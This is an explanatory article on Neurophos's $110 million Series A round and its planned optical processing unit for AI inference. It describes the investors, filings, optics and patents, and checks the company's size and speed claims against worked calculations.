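# Neurophos's $110 million funding round and its photonic AI chip: what was announced and how to check the claims

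## What Neurophos announced, and the background needed to judge it

Neurophos, a semiconductor startup in Austin, Texas, is developing a processor for artificial intelligence (AI) that does most of its arithmetic with light. It calls the device an optical processing unit, or OPU. The OPU is meant to compete with the graphics processing unit (GPU), the electronic chip, usually from Nvidia, on which most AI models now run. On 22 January 2026, Neurophos announced that it had raised $110 million in a round led by Gates Frontier, Bill Gates's investment vehicle. The company had no product on sale. It expected its first commercial systems in 2028, according to the trade report *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026).

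### The funding round

The deal was a Series A. Startups tend to raise money in stages, starting with a small pre-seed or seed round to test whether an idea is feasible. The Series A is usually the first large sale of shares to venture capital funds, and it pays for turning a prototype into a product. The investors receive shares and no promise of repayment, so they lose their money if the startup fails. According to Neurophos's press release, which the chip-startup incubator Silicon Catalyst (2026) republished, the round was oversubscribed (investors offered more than the company had set out to take) and brought total funding to $118 million.

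Besides Gates Frontier, the release names as main participants M12 (Microsoft's venture fund), Carbon Direct Capital, Aramco Ventures, Bosch Ventures, Tectonic Ventures and Space Capital. Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Fund Leads $110 Million Funding in Chip Upstart* (2026) notes that Aramco Ventures belongs to Saudi Arabia's state-owned oil producer. The release also lists MetaVC Partners and Mana Ventures, which had both backed the company before, and Alumni Ventures, DNX Ventures, Gaingels, Geometry, Morgan Creek Capital and Silicon Catalyst Ventures. Verdict adds Wonderstone Ventures. The release does not give the amount each investor contributed, so Microsoft's share could be large or small.

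Readers can check the sum against a regulatory filing. American companies that sell shares privately report the sale to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form D within 15 days of the first sale. Innolope's *Neurophos Inc*, a page compiled from such filings, lists one dated 16 March 2026 for $109,171,214, less than one percent below the announced figure. The date is a little odd because it falls more than seven weeks after the announcement, but a later closing, a late filing or an amended form would each explain it.

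Neurophos did not disclose a valuation. Neither the release nor *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Cooley, gives one, and the funding database StartupIntros leaves the field blank. The amount raised does not by itself show what the company is worth, since $110 million would buy 11 percent of a company worth $1 billion after the investment, or 44 percent of one worth $250 million.

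According to the release, the money would fund OPU modules ready for data centers, a full software stack, and early-access hardware for developers. Neurophos also planned to expand its Austin headquarters and open an engineering site in San Francisco. Particle.news' *Neurophos Raises $110 Million to Scale Photonic AI Chips* puts the planned Austin hires at about 80.

### Where the company came from

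Metamaterials affect light or radio waves through tiny structures built into them rather than through their chemistry. Duke University in North Carolina was an early center of this research. Its best-known metamaterials researcher was the physicist David Smith, whose 2006 work with colleagues is associated with invisibility cloaks. Smith later led Metacept, which worked alongside the Duke research group as an incubator for metamaterials companies. Neurophos, founded in 2020, came out of Metacept.

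The 2026 release names Patrick Bowen, the chief executive, and Andrew Traverso as the founders. Both had been researchers at Duke and had earlier ties to companies linked to Nathan Myhrvold, the former Microsoft executive who co-founded Intellectual Ventures, according to the analyst site XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026). But accounts of who founded the company differ. Around the time of the seed round, GeekWire found Tom Driscoll, the founder of the metamaterials radar company Echodyne, listed on the Neurophos website as co-founder and chief technology officer. The investor database Preqin's *Neurophos Inc* still names Bowen and Driscoll as founders. By January 2026, Hod Finkelstein was chief technology officer.

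The seed round raised $7.2 million in December 2023. Silicon Catalyst's *Neurophos Raises $7.2 Million Round* (2023) reports that Gates Frontier led that round too, with support from MetaVC Partners and Mana Ventures. MetaVC had already given Neurophos its initial funding and an exclusive license to use MetaVC's portfolio of metamaterials inventions for optical computing. Bowen told GeekWire that this earlier stage consisted of $1.8 million raised with MetaVC and $1 million in convertible debt, a loan that normally turns into shares at a later round. The $109.2 million from the Form D, $7.2 million of seed money and $1.8 million of pre-seed money add up to $118.2 million, which roughly matches the announced total if the convertible debt is either left out or already included in the seed figure.

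MetaVC is a fund that Gates and Myhrvold back, so Gates's money was behind Neurophos at every stage, and the lead investor of 2026 was not new to the technology. MetaVC's managing partner, Chris Alliegro, also sits on the Neurophos board. M12, Aramco Ventures and Bosch Ventures are not among the named seed investors, so their investment is better evidence that the company had persuaded people outside its original circle.

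### The arithmetic inside a language model

Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Training fixes the model's weights, which for a large language model are billions of numbers stored in rectangular grids, or matrices. At inference the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, and passes that vector through layer after layer of weights. Most of the work in each layer is multiplying vectors by matrices. With a matrix of only two rows and two columns the calculation looks like this:

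```
| 2  1 |   | 5 |   | 2×5 + 1×6 |   | 16 |
| 3  4 | × | 6 | = | 3×5 + 4×6 | = | 39 |
```

Multiplying each row of weights by the input vector gives one number of the output. Multiplying one weight by one input and adding the product to a running total is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and the example needs four of them, one for each weight. By convention, a MAC counts as two operations, so the example takes eight. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying an *m* by *k* matrix by a *k* by *n* matrix takes 2*mnk* operations, which here is 2 × 2 × 1 × 2. Neurophos promises an array of 1,024 by 1,024 elements. Multiplying a matrix of that size by one vector takes 1,048,576 MACs, or about 2.1 million operations.

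A language model performs several such products in every layer. *FlashQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing models, lists them: the projections that prepare each token for attention (the mechanism by which tokens use information from one another), the projection after attention, and the two large steps of the feedforward network that follows. In typical workloads, these products account for most of the operations and most of the running time. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* omits most of the other steps from its operation count because they require negligible computation compared with the matrix work.

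This is the whole case for a machine specialized in matrix multiplication, and it is a good one, but the time spent on other operations is "negligible" on existing chips and may not be on a chip that speeds up only the matrix products. If matrix products took 95 percent of the running time and a new processor did them 100 times faster, the other 5 percent would take as long as before, and the whole job would run only about 17 times faster.

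The shape of the matrix products also changes during a single request. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and multiplies many token vectors by the same weights together, so the work is matrix times matrix. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the tokens before it. For each token, the model has to compute *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a weight matrix and *x* is a single vector (*GPUFREELINSCALELLM*, 2026). GPUs handle prefill well, but *APT-LLM* (2025) observes that the matrix-vector work of decode makes poorer use of their specialized matrix circuits.

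### FLOPS and four-bit numbers

Chip makers rate processors in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and an exaFLOPS is 10^18. The equivalent units for whole-number arithmetic are petaOPS and exaOPS. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations to produce one token, because each weight takes part in one MAC, which is a multiplication and an addition. A chip that sustained one petaFLOPS could therefore produce about 7,000 tokens a second. However, ratings are peak speeds, and real workloads run below them, often far below.

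A rating also means little without its number format. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while four bits can represent only 16. The whole-number format INT4 usually represents the integers from −8 to 7, while the common version of the floating-point format FP4 has values more closely spaced around zero: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives. INT4 rounds 0.4 to 0 and 4.9 to 5, while FP4 rounds them to 0.5 and 4. In practice, software rescales blocks of weights to make good use of the available values, but the weights are still rounded.

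Engineers accept the rounding because numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller and use less energy. Seventy billion weights, for example, fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at four. The choice of format can also greatly change a headline performance figure. According to XPU.pub, Neurophos rates its planned server, which company renderings show with eight OPUs, at 2,000 petaFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 petaFLOPS in FP16, the 16-bit format, a drop by a factor of 1,250. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, XPU.pub gives 720 petaFLOPS in FP4 and 360 in FP16, a drop by half. Neurophos earlier planned an 8-bit accelerator, according to an EE Times interview after the seed round, which Yole Group reposted.

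### Why electricity sets the limit

For decades chip makers could add transistors without adding much heat. Physics World describes two rules of thumb from that period: Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and Dennard scaling, that power density stays about the same as transistors shrink. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Since then, packing more computation into a chip has generally meant supplying more power and removing more heat.

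A data center faces the same problem at the scale of a building, because its grid connection has a fixed capacity and new power lines and generating plants can take years. A current Nvidia GPU draws 1.2 kilowatts, according to XPU.pub, so the 72 GPUs in a rack draw about 86 kilowatts. A site with a 10-megawatt connection could run at most around 8,300 GPUs, and fewer in practice because networking and cooling also need power. If the operator can't get more electricity, it needs more operations per joule to do more computation. A chip that performed twice as many operations per joule would double the amount of computation the site could do.

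The 2023 seed announcement used an International Energy Agency analysis to put data centers' 2022 electricity consumption at 240 to 340 terawatt-hours, or 1 to 1.3 percent of world demand. In 2024, Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* reported the agency's forecast that AI would use ten times as much power in 2026 as in 2023. The forecast gives a fair idea of the expectations on which companies like Neurophos were raising money.

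### The claims to check

Four statements in the January release are specific enough to check:

1. The OPU delivers up to 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of current leading chips.
2. A single chip integrates more than one million micron-scale optical processing elements.
3. The optical modulators, the devices that act on the light, are a 10,000-fold miniaturization of earlier photonic elements.
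4. The OPU is a "practical, drop-in replacement for GPUs in data centers."

The release gives the figure of 100 without naming a competitor, number format or workload, and "up to" makes it a best case. The claim is also in the present tense, which makes it easy to misread. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Neurophos gets $110M to replace electrons with photons* (2026) attributed the hundredfold performance to the company's prototype chips, which the release does not do. Peddie, in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, treats the advantage over GPUs as theoretical and gives the target as 0.47 exaFLOPS in FP4 or INT4. The release's title calls the chips "exaflop-scale". Space Capital, an investor, gives a higher figure of more than one exaOPS on its page *Neurophos* and attributes it to simulations.

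The miniaturization claim depends on which earlier element is used for comparison. In 2023 Bowen said 8,000 times smaller, and the seed announcement gave both that figure and "more than 1000 times smaller". The comparison then was with a standard optical component of perhaps 200 by 20 microns. By the time TechSpot reported the 10,000-fold figure, Bowen was describing the equivalent standard devices as about two millimeters long.

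"Drop-in replacement" is the hardest of the four to define. Taken literally, it would mean that a data center could replace its GPUs with OPUs and keep running the same models and software. In *Neurophos*, Harold reports a somewhat narrower claim from Bowen, that the chip is designed to act like a drop-in replacement and that its advantage in performance per watt is greatest in prefill. XPU.pub lists software among the hurdles the company still faces, and calls it the challenge that has stymied other makers of AI accelerators.

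## How the chip is meant to multiply matrices with light

The OPU would use light only to compute the product *Wx*. Ordinary electronics would do the rest, with memory chips holding the model and digital circuits handling the steps between matrix products. The most detailed public account of the optical part is an interview that Bowen gave EE Times in 2024. Some of it may be out of date, because Neurophos has since changed the number format and the planned size of the array.

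### One multiplication from memory to result

A light wave has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (how far through its cycle it is at a given moment). An optical processor can use amplitude for the size of a number and phase for its sign, because shifting a wave by half a cycle turns it upside down, making it the negative of the original. The processor can multiply by reflecting a beam off a surface. For example, if a beam of amplitude 0.6 hits a surface that reflects three quarters of the amplitude, the reflected beam has an amplitude of 0.45. The processor can add by overlapping two beams, because their amplitudes add together.

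In the OPU, one matrix product would go roughly like this:

1. The chip reads a block of weights from memory. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn each weight into a voltage, and each voltage sets one element of the metasurface, a flat array of tiny structures whose shapes and settings determine how it reflects light.
2. The chip reads an input vector. More DACs drive fast modulators on a silicon-photonic chip, which guides laser light through channels in silicon. Each modulator writes one input value onto a beam.
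3. An optical system projects the beams through free space (the open gap above the chips) onto the metasurface, where each input lights up one column of elements.
4. Each element reflects its share of the light, scaled by its weight.
5. The optics gather the reflected light from each row onto a detector, where the waves add up.
6. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the detector's signal into a number for the digital circuits.

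The interview does not cover how the light reaches the correct column or returns from the correct row. Steps 3 and 5 therefore follow the textbook design for an optical vector-matrix multiplier, and the company's optics may differ.

The weights stay on the metasurface while the chip multiplies them by one input vector after another. Engineers call this in-memory computing because the same device stores the weight and does the multiplication. It suits the hardware Bowen described, in which the silicon photonics was fast and the metasurface was very dense but slow to change.

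The small matrix from the background section can serve as an example, with one weight changed from 1 to −3:

```
| 2  -3 |   | 5 |   | 2×5 − 3×6 |   | -8 |
| 3   4 | × | 6 | = | 3×5 + 4×6 | = | 39 |
```

An element can't reflect more light than it receives, so the weights have to lie between −1 and 1. Dividing the weights by 4 and the inputs by 10 brings both into range, and the electronics can then multiply the results by 40.

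| Element | Input | Weight | Reflected wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Top right | 0.6 | −0.75 | −0.450 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bottom right | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.600 |

The top right element reflects three quarters of the amplitude and also shifts the wave by half a cycle. At the upper detector this wave meets the one from the top left element and more than cancels it, leaving −0.200. The lower detector receives 0.975. Multiplied by 40, these are −8 and 39. (The table ignores the light lost in splitting each input between two rows, which weakens every path by the same known factor.)

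### Recovering the minus sign

The detectors respond to intensity, which is the square of the amplitude, so the upper detector would register 0.04 and the lower one about 0.95. The square root of 0.04 could be 0.2 or −0.2, so although the subtraction inside the row has worked, the chip can't determine from these readings whether the total was 8 or −8.

Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023), in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the usual remedy, which is interference with a second wave. Call the unknown wave *y* and add a reference wave *r* of known size. Take one reading with the reference in step and another with the reference upside down, then subtract:

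(*y* + *r*)² − (*y* − *r*)² = 4*ry*

With *r* = 1, the upper row gives 0.64 − 1.44 = −0.80. Dividing by 4 gives −0.2, with the sign preserved. The lower row gives about 3.901 − 0.001 = 3.9, or 0.975 after dividing by 4. The subtraction also removes the effect of the squaring, so doubling the result doubles the signal.

This requires a second reading. To allow for negative numbers, Bowen and colleagues double the conversion energy in their general energy model, whichever analog technology is used. Hardware that can store only positive weights has to run the positive and negative weights separately and subtract one result from the other. In the example, the two results would be (10, 39) and (18, 0). Neurophos's metasurface could avoid these separate runs because, according to EE Times, it controls both amplitude and phase.

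Interference also requires a very steady optical path. At a wavelength of 1.55 microns, which Bowen and colleagues use in their analysis, a change of 0.1 micron in the signal's path but not the reference's would lower the reading by about 8 percent. A change of 0.78 micron would flip its sign. *SELF-REFERENCING DETECTION OF FIELDS OF 4-F CONVOLUTION LENS SYSTEMS* (2024), a Neurophos patent application listed by the European Patent Office, describes a way to reduce this problem. The same modulator puts both the data and a constant reference onto the light, then varies the phase between them. Both waves travel through the same lens, so warming or vibration that lengthens their paths equally doesn't affect the reading. Whether the OPU uses this scheme is not public.

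### Why interferometer meshes stayed small

Earlier photonic processors mostly kept the light inside the chip. Their basic component was the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam between two channels, delays the light in one of them, and recombines the two halves so that they interfere. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits, so the device acts as an adjustable beamsplitter. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that multiplies matrices with an array of these beamsplitters, a design from a 2017 paper.

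With two beams *a* and *b* coming in, and the phases suitably set, an interferometer sends out

*a* cos *θ* − *b* sin *θ* and *a* sin *θ* + *b* cos *θ*,

where the delay sets the angle *θ*. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.6 and an angle of 45 degrees, the outputs are about −0.07 and 0.78. A single interferometer can only mix two beams in this way. To multiply by an arbitrary matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns, the standard recipe factors the matrix into two meshes of interferometers with a line of attenuators between them. That takes about *N*² devices, and the light passes through roughly 2*N* of them one after another.

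A long chain of interferometers is a problem because each one loses some light. Suppose each loses 0.1 decibel, or 2.3 percent. In a mesh for a 64 by 64 matrix, the light crosses about 128 interferometers and 5 percent of it comes out. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, it crosses about 2,048, and roughly one photon in 3 × 10^20 gets through. Even if each interferometer lost only 0.01 decibel, less than 1 percent of the light would get through the larger mesh.

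Bowen told EE Times that absorption is in practice an even worse problem than multiple scattering, in which light bounces between modulators and reaches the detectors by unintended routes. Because of both, he said, the result "will only be approximately a matrix multiplication", which limits the size of the array and the precision of its answers. Another disadvantage of a mesh is that each weight depends on the settings of many interferometers, so one badly set interferometer disturbs many weights.

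The devices also take up a lot of space. Bowen gave the size of an interferometer from a foundry's standard design library as 200 by 20 microns. A 1,024 by 1,024 array of them would cover about 4,200 square millimeters even with no gaps, nearly five times the 858 square millimeters that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Real arrays need gaps, and Bowen and colleagues put the typical published array at 40 by 40, with 100 to 400 microns from one element to the next. At 250 microns, a 1,024 by 1,024 array would measure 256 millimeters on a side, too large to fit on a round silicon wafer 300 millimeters across.

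A small array can still process a large matrix, one block at a time. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 16 blocks on a 1,024 by 1,024 array and 10,609 on a 40 by 40 array. On the small array, each output number arrives as 103 partial sums, and the electronics have to digitize, store and add each one. Handling these sums uses up much of the saving from computing with light. Bowen said an in-memory array should hold "megabytes, not kilobytes". At 8 bits per weight, a 40 by 40 array holds 1.6 kilobytes and a 1,024 by 1,024 array holds about one megabyte. At the four bits that Neurophos now advertises, the larger array holds half a megabyte.

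Bowen thinks this inability to scale is why most other optical computing companies "failed or pivoted", though he acknowledged that people disagree about the reasons. He has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the loss and area calculations support it for large meshes.

### One reflection off a metasurface

His alternative is to bring the light in from above. A beam that reaches the array through free space reflects off one element and leaves without crossing the other million, so the loss at the weights doesn't grow with the size of the array. Bowen called the third dimension "really the only way" to get this single interaction. He also called it the best way to spread light evenly over the array, which he said silicon photonics struggles to do on big chips.

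The elements are resonators, structures in which light of a particular wavelength builds up, as sound does in an organ pipe. Each is much smaller than the wavelength, so light interacts with it somewhat as it would with an atom, and engineers call such structures meta-atoms. Bowen stressed the importance of spacing them half a wavelength apart. An array that fine can in theory produce almost any pattern of reflected light, because light traveling through open space carries no finer detail.

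Other photonic designs already use a compact resonator called a micro-ring, which is a tiny loop of light-guiding channel. Its weakness is its sensitivity to temperature. The quality factor, or Q, of a resonator is its resonant frequency divided by the width of the resonance, so a high Q means a narrow response. A ring with a Q of 10,000 at 1.55 microns responds over a band about 0.16 nanometers wide. The resonance of a silicon ring typically drifts by a little under 0.1 nanometers per degree Celsius, so two degrees of warming can push the ring off its working wavelength, and such rings need local heaters to stay calibrated. With a Q of 100, the band would be about 16 nanometers wide and the same two degrees would hardly matter.

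A narrow resonance has an advantage, however, because a small voltage changes the output a great deal. A low-Q resonator loses that advantage. Bowen's answer was to group many weak resonators so that "collectively, they provide good dynamic range", meaning a wide enough span between the dimmest and brightest reflection. This is physically plausible, but the whole array depends on it, and Neurophos has not disclosed the details of the metasurface, according to XPU.pub.

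Sending light through free space creates problems that a waveguide doesn't have. The optics must keep each beam from spilling onto neighboring elements and keep the path lengths nearly equal. At the planned 56 gigahertz, light travels 5.4 millimeters per clock cycle, which is about the width of the array. If the path to one edge of the array were several millimeters longer than the path to the other, parts of two successive input vectors would arrive at a detector together. A well-designed lens system equalizes its paths, so this is an engineering requirement more than an objection. Bowen told EE Times that the idea "sounds crazy" because of the noise one would expect, but that the company believed its projection system had solved these problems.

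### The package

In the 2024 plan, three pieces of silicon (dies) would share one package. The metasurface die would be made with a standard chip process of 28 nanometers or smaller. The silicon-photonic die would need a specialist process, which is one reason to make the two separately. A third, digital die would control the system and hold fast on-chip memory (SRAM) and a vector processing unit. That unit would compute the nonlinear functions between matrix products. These functions are awkward to compute with light because photons don't readily interact with one another, as a researcher quoted by MIT explains.

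The metasurface and photonic dies would sit side by side, an arrangement called 2.5D packaging. Light would travel up from the photonic die to a set of mirrors, reflect down onto the metasurface, and return the same way.

The design in the company's later white paper still uses a folded light path, according to XPU.pub. Reflectors put the optical inputs and outputs in the same plane, which would allow the photonics to sit on top of a chip. This may be a different stack from the one Bowen described in 2024, or the same stack described differently. In the white paper, the company promises an array of 1,024 by 1,024 elements, smaller than the one Bowen discussed in 2024, when he talked of evenly lighting an array several thousand elements on a side.

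Interviews from 2026 also describe a good deal of electronics. The engineers call the supporting logic "the boondoggle". TechSpot reports that the first chip, the Tulkas T100, has one optical core, many vector units, SRAM, 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a "dual-reticle" design. A reticle is the mask that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, so the term suggests that the silicon covers two full exposures. If so, its total area would be about 1,700 square millimeters, and the 25-square-millimeter optical core would take up 1.5 percent of it.

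Press accounts disagree on some basic points. TechSpot describes light passing through the metamaterial, whereas EE Times describes it being reflected. *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors 10,000x smaller*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Bowen referring to a "single photonic sensor" of 1,000 by 1,000. He very likely said "tensor", since a tensor core is the part of an AI chip that multiplies matrices. Peddie says the metasurface modulators enable 50 to 56 gigahertz operation, but in 2024 Bowen put their switching speed at about one megahertz and said the silicon photonics did the fast work. Both can be true if 56 gigahertz is the rate at which new input vectors arrive. Otherwise, Neurophos has developed a very different metasurface since 2024.

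Neurophos says that its metasurface contains only standard foundry materials. An outside analyst at XPU.pub speculates that these are the metals and insulators already found in ordinary chips, and that an electric field changes the insulator's optical properties. That would explain how the company could use a standard factory. The analyst also notes that Neurophos is already pre-selling its server but has not described how several OPUs would work together.

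### What the patents add

Patents reveal some of what the company withholds. TREA's *Patrick Bowen* lists filings under his name, including two granted US patents on computing with metamaterials. Patent 11,120,332, on computation with optical metamaterials, dates from September 2021 and belongs to Neurophos. Patent 11,843,182, from December 2023, covers "adjustable resonant" metamaterials, which sound similar to the resonators Bowen described a few months later. The list also includes a 2023 Neurophos application for metamaterial elements tuned with liquid crystal. Liquid crystal is not a standard foundry material, so this application probably doesn't describe the OPU.

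Bowen's application *OPTOELECTRONIC COMPUTING SYSTEMS AND FOLDED 4F CONVOLUTION LENSES* (2023) is the most informative filing on the optics. It starts from the 4F system, an old optical instrument named for the four focal lengths between its input and its detector. The first lens converts an image into its Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of wave patterns. A modulator then scales each pattern, and a second lens converts the result back into an image. Together, these steps perform a convolution, the operation in which an image-recognition network slides a small filter across a whole picture.

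In the folded version, the middle modulator is a mirror. It sends the light back through the first lens, so one lens does the work of two, and the input modulator and the detector can share a package. Bowen and colleagues explain that in the straight version, the results arrive on a separate chip, four focal lengths from where they are needed for the next layer of the network, and that carrying so much data back electronically would use more energy than the optics had saved. The white paper's reflectors, which put inputs and outputs in one plane, seem to derive from this idea.

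But the 4F system performs convolutions, while the OPU multiplies by general matrices, which language models need. A convolution on *m* values needs only *m* settings in a 4F system, but a general *m* by *m* matrix has *m*² independent weights. A million-element metasurface could therefore filter a million-pixel image in the older machine, but in the OPU it can hold only a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and take 1,000 inputs at a time. XPU.pub notes that Neurophos's early efforts tackled convolutions. The 4F filings date from that period, so they are better evidence about the company's optics than about its present chip.

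The folded-lens application claims a lens system that can carry more than a million separate points with a numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light a lens accepts) of at least 0.2. At a wavelength of 1.55 microns, a lens with that minimum aperture resolves points about 4.7 microns apart. One version uses seven glass lens elements, another uses four of zinc selenide, and a third uses three of silicon. So by 2023 the company had, on paper, a lens that could just about serve an array of a million elements five microns apart, the spacing its recent figures imply.

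### The 10,000-fold size claim

TechSpot puts the area of the optical core at about 25 square millimeters, and daily.dev, summarizing an IEEE Spectrum article, says the 1,000 by 1,000 array fits on a chip of 5 by 5 millimeters. That gives each of the million elements 25 square microns, or a pitch (the distance from one element to the next) of 5 microns, so the January release's term "micron-scale" is fair. If circuits around the edge use some of the 25 square millimeters, the elements are a little smaller.

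The table compares the 25-square-micron element and a hypothetical half-square-micron one with several older devices that could serve as the baseline.

| Older device | Area in square microns | Times larger than a 25-square-micron element | Times larger than a 0.5-square-micron element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer of 200 × 20 microns (EE Times) | 4,000 | 160 | 8,000 |
| Photonic array cell at a 250-micron pitch (Bowen and colleagues) | 62,500 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
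| 2-millimeter device (TechSpot), if 20 microns wide | 40,000 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| The same, if 125 microns wide | 250,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

The 8,000-fold figure from 2024 probably compared an interferometer with a single meta-atom. An element 8,000 times smaller than the interferometer Bowen cited would cover half a square micron, making it about 0.7 micron on a side. That is close to half of a 1.55-micron wavelength, the spacing Bowen wanted for his meta-atoms. Each 5-micron cell of the array now planned covers 25 square microns, which is only 160 times smaller than the interferometer. About 40 meta-atoms at half-wavelength spacing would fit in each cell, which agrees with his remark about grouping weak resonators. But each weight then needs a whole cell, so the 160-fold figure is the relevant one.

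The newer figure can hold for the whole cell if the 2-millimeter device takes up a strip 125 microns wide. Bowen's published remarks give only the length. The strip could be that wide if it includes wiring and spacing, but at a width of 20 microns the ratio falls to 1,600, and comparing lengths alone gives 400.

The two kinds of device also differ in function. Two millimeters is a normal length for the fast silicon modulators that write data onto light in optical links, and those change state tens of billions of times a second. A metasurface element that only holds a weight can switch much more slowly. The 2024 design still needed fast modulators for its inputs, about a thousand for an array of this size. At 2 millimeters by 20 microns each, they would cover about 41 square millimeters, more than the metasurface itself. The design saves space because it needs about a thousand of these large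 devices instead of a million.

The fairest of these comparisons is between the spacing of elements in each array, since spacing determines how many weights fit on a chip. Bowen and colleagues give a pitch of 100 to 400 microns for silicon photonics, so a 5-micron pitch reduces the area per element by a factor of 400 to 6,400. The "more than 1000 times smaller" in Silicon Catalyst's seed announcement is correct relative to any older array with a pitch above about 160 microns. That is a large advance if the elements work, though it falls short of the company's claim of 10,000 times.

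OPU elements have no size advantage over the pixels of spatial light modulators, the liquid-crystal or micromirror panels used in projectors. According to EE Times, those pixels are several microns across, about the size of an OPU element. Neurophos claims that its elements switch much faster than those panels and control amplitude and phase together. In their 2023 model, Bowen and colleagues assumed a modulator panel with a pitch of 2.5 microns and about 2,048 elements on a side. That panel would have measured about 5 by 5 millimeters, the same as the array Neurophos now plans, but with four times as many elements.

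Bowen's own test in 2026 was whether enough optical devices fit on a chip to compete with digital electronics. Bowen and colleagues estimate that the multipliers in Google's TPU, an AI chip made in a 28-nanometer process, sit 34.8 microns apart, so each has about 1,200 square microns. An OPU element would take up about one forty-eighth of that. But multipliers on newer digital chips are considerably smaller, and the OPU figure leaves out the input modulators, detectors and converters its elements need to do the same job.

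## Checking the speed claim

Neurophos has published several speeds for the OPU, all of them projections. A reader can check them against the size of the array and the rate at which it takes in data. Each element performs one MAC, or two operations, whenever a new input vector arrives, so

peak operations per second = rows × columns × 2 × input vectors per second.

With 1,024 rows, 1,024 columns and one vector per cycle at 56 gigahertz, this comes to 1.174 × 10^17 operations per second, or 117 petaOPS. This is a ceiling because it assumes a vector arrives every cycle and the array never pauses to change its weights.

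The company's own figures are higher, mainly 235 and 470 petaOPS. These are almost exactly two and four times 117.44, which come to 234.9 and 469.8. The 1,000 by 1,000 array that most press reports describe would give 224 and 448 instead. Neurophos therefore seems to have calculated 117.44 from 1,024 by 1,024 elements at 56 gigahertz, or something arithmetically equivalent, and then multiplied it by two and by four.

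Nearly all of the OPU's speed comes from its clock. Nvidia's 2026 chip, the Rubin GPU, is rated at 50 petaFLOPS in FP4 for inference, according to Skila AI. Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors* gives a boost clock of 2.6 gigahertz for another Nvidia GPU. At that clock, Rubin would need about 9.6 million MACs per cycle to reach its rating, while the OPU's array does 1.05 million. So the "enormous" optical core has about a ninth as many multipliers as the GPU and has to make up the difference by running more than 20 times as fast.

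That puts a heavy demand on the converters. For each vector, an array of this size takes 1,024 input values and produces 1,024 output values. At 56 gigahertz, that means about 57 trillion conversions a second at the input and as many at the output. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) assumes DACs and ADCs that run at 10 billion samples a second. With those, the same array would peak at 21 petaOPS. Telecom equipment already uses converters several times faster, so 56 gigahertz is plausible, but they use a lot of energy.

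### The published specifications

Neurophos's speed figures have changed since its seed round. In 2023, eeNews Europe's *Optical AI chip startup Neurophos raises $7.2m, joins Silicon Catalyst* reported a roadmap to more than one million TOPS (trillions of operations per second), or one exaOPS. By 2025 the figure for a single chip was 234 petaOPS at clock speeds above 100 gigahertz, according to TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU*. After the Series A, TechCrunch gave 235 petaOPS at 56 gigahertz and 675 watts. TechSpot and a TechRadar article, *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing*, instead gave 470 petaFLOPS and one to two kilowatts for the Tulkas T100.

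A summary of Anastasi In Tech's YouTube video *This Breakthrough Could Kill the GPU Race* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 1.2 million TOPS for a single unit, then gives 235 petaOPS a few paragraphs later without explaining the difference. DevX repeats the 1.2 million figure in wording so close to the video's that it is probably not independent confirmation.

| Date | Source | Device | Peak speed | Power |
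|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | eeNews Europe | Roadmap | Over 1,000 petaOPS | Not given |
| 2025 | TechRadar | One chip, above 100 GHz | 234 petaOPS | Not given |
| January 2026 | TechCrunch | One OPU, 56 GHz | 235 petaOPS | 675 W |
| Early 2026 | TechSpot | Tulkas T100, 56 GHz | 470 petaFLOPS, FP4/INT4 | 1–2 kW |
| 2026 | XPU.pub | Server with eight OPUs, 56 GHz | 2,000 petaFLOPS, FP4 | 10 kW |
| February 2026 | Anastasi In Tech | One unit, 56 GHz | 1,200 petaOPS | Not given |
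| Undated | Space Capital | Simulated chip | Over 1,000 petaOPS | Not given |

The server's speed doesn't match the T100's specification. Dividing 2,000 petaFLOPS among eight OPUs gives 250 each, close to the 235-petaOPS version, whereas eight T100s at 470 petaOPS would total 3,760. XPU.pub labels the machine a Tulkas T100 server, so the same product name has two ratings that differ by nearly a factor of two. The server's power fits either version. Eight OPUs at 675 watts would draw 5.4 kilowatts, leaving 4.6 kilowatts for the rest of the machine, while eight T100s at the low end of their power range would draw 8 kilowatts.

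The figures above one exaOPS require a bigger array. At 56 gigahertz, one exaOPS takes about 3,000 elements on a side, and 1.2 exaOPS about 3,270. Both sizes fit the "several-thousand-by-several-thousand" array that Bowen discussed in 2024, so these figures may describe an earlier design or a later generation.

### Where the extra factors of two might come from

Neither the January press release nor the trade coverage explains why the published speeds are two and four times what one array would deliver, and several explanations are consistent with the numbers.

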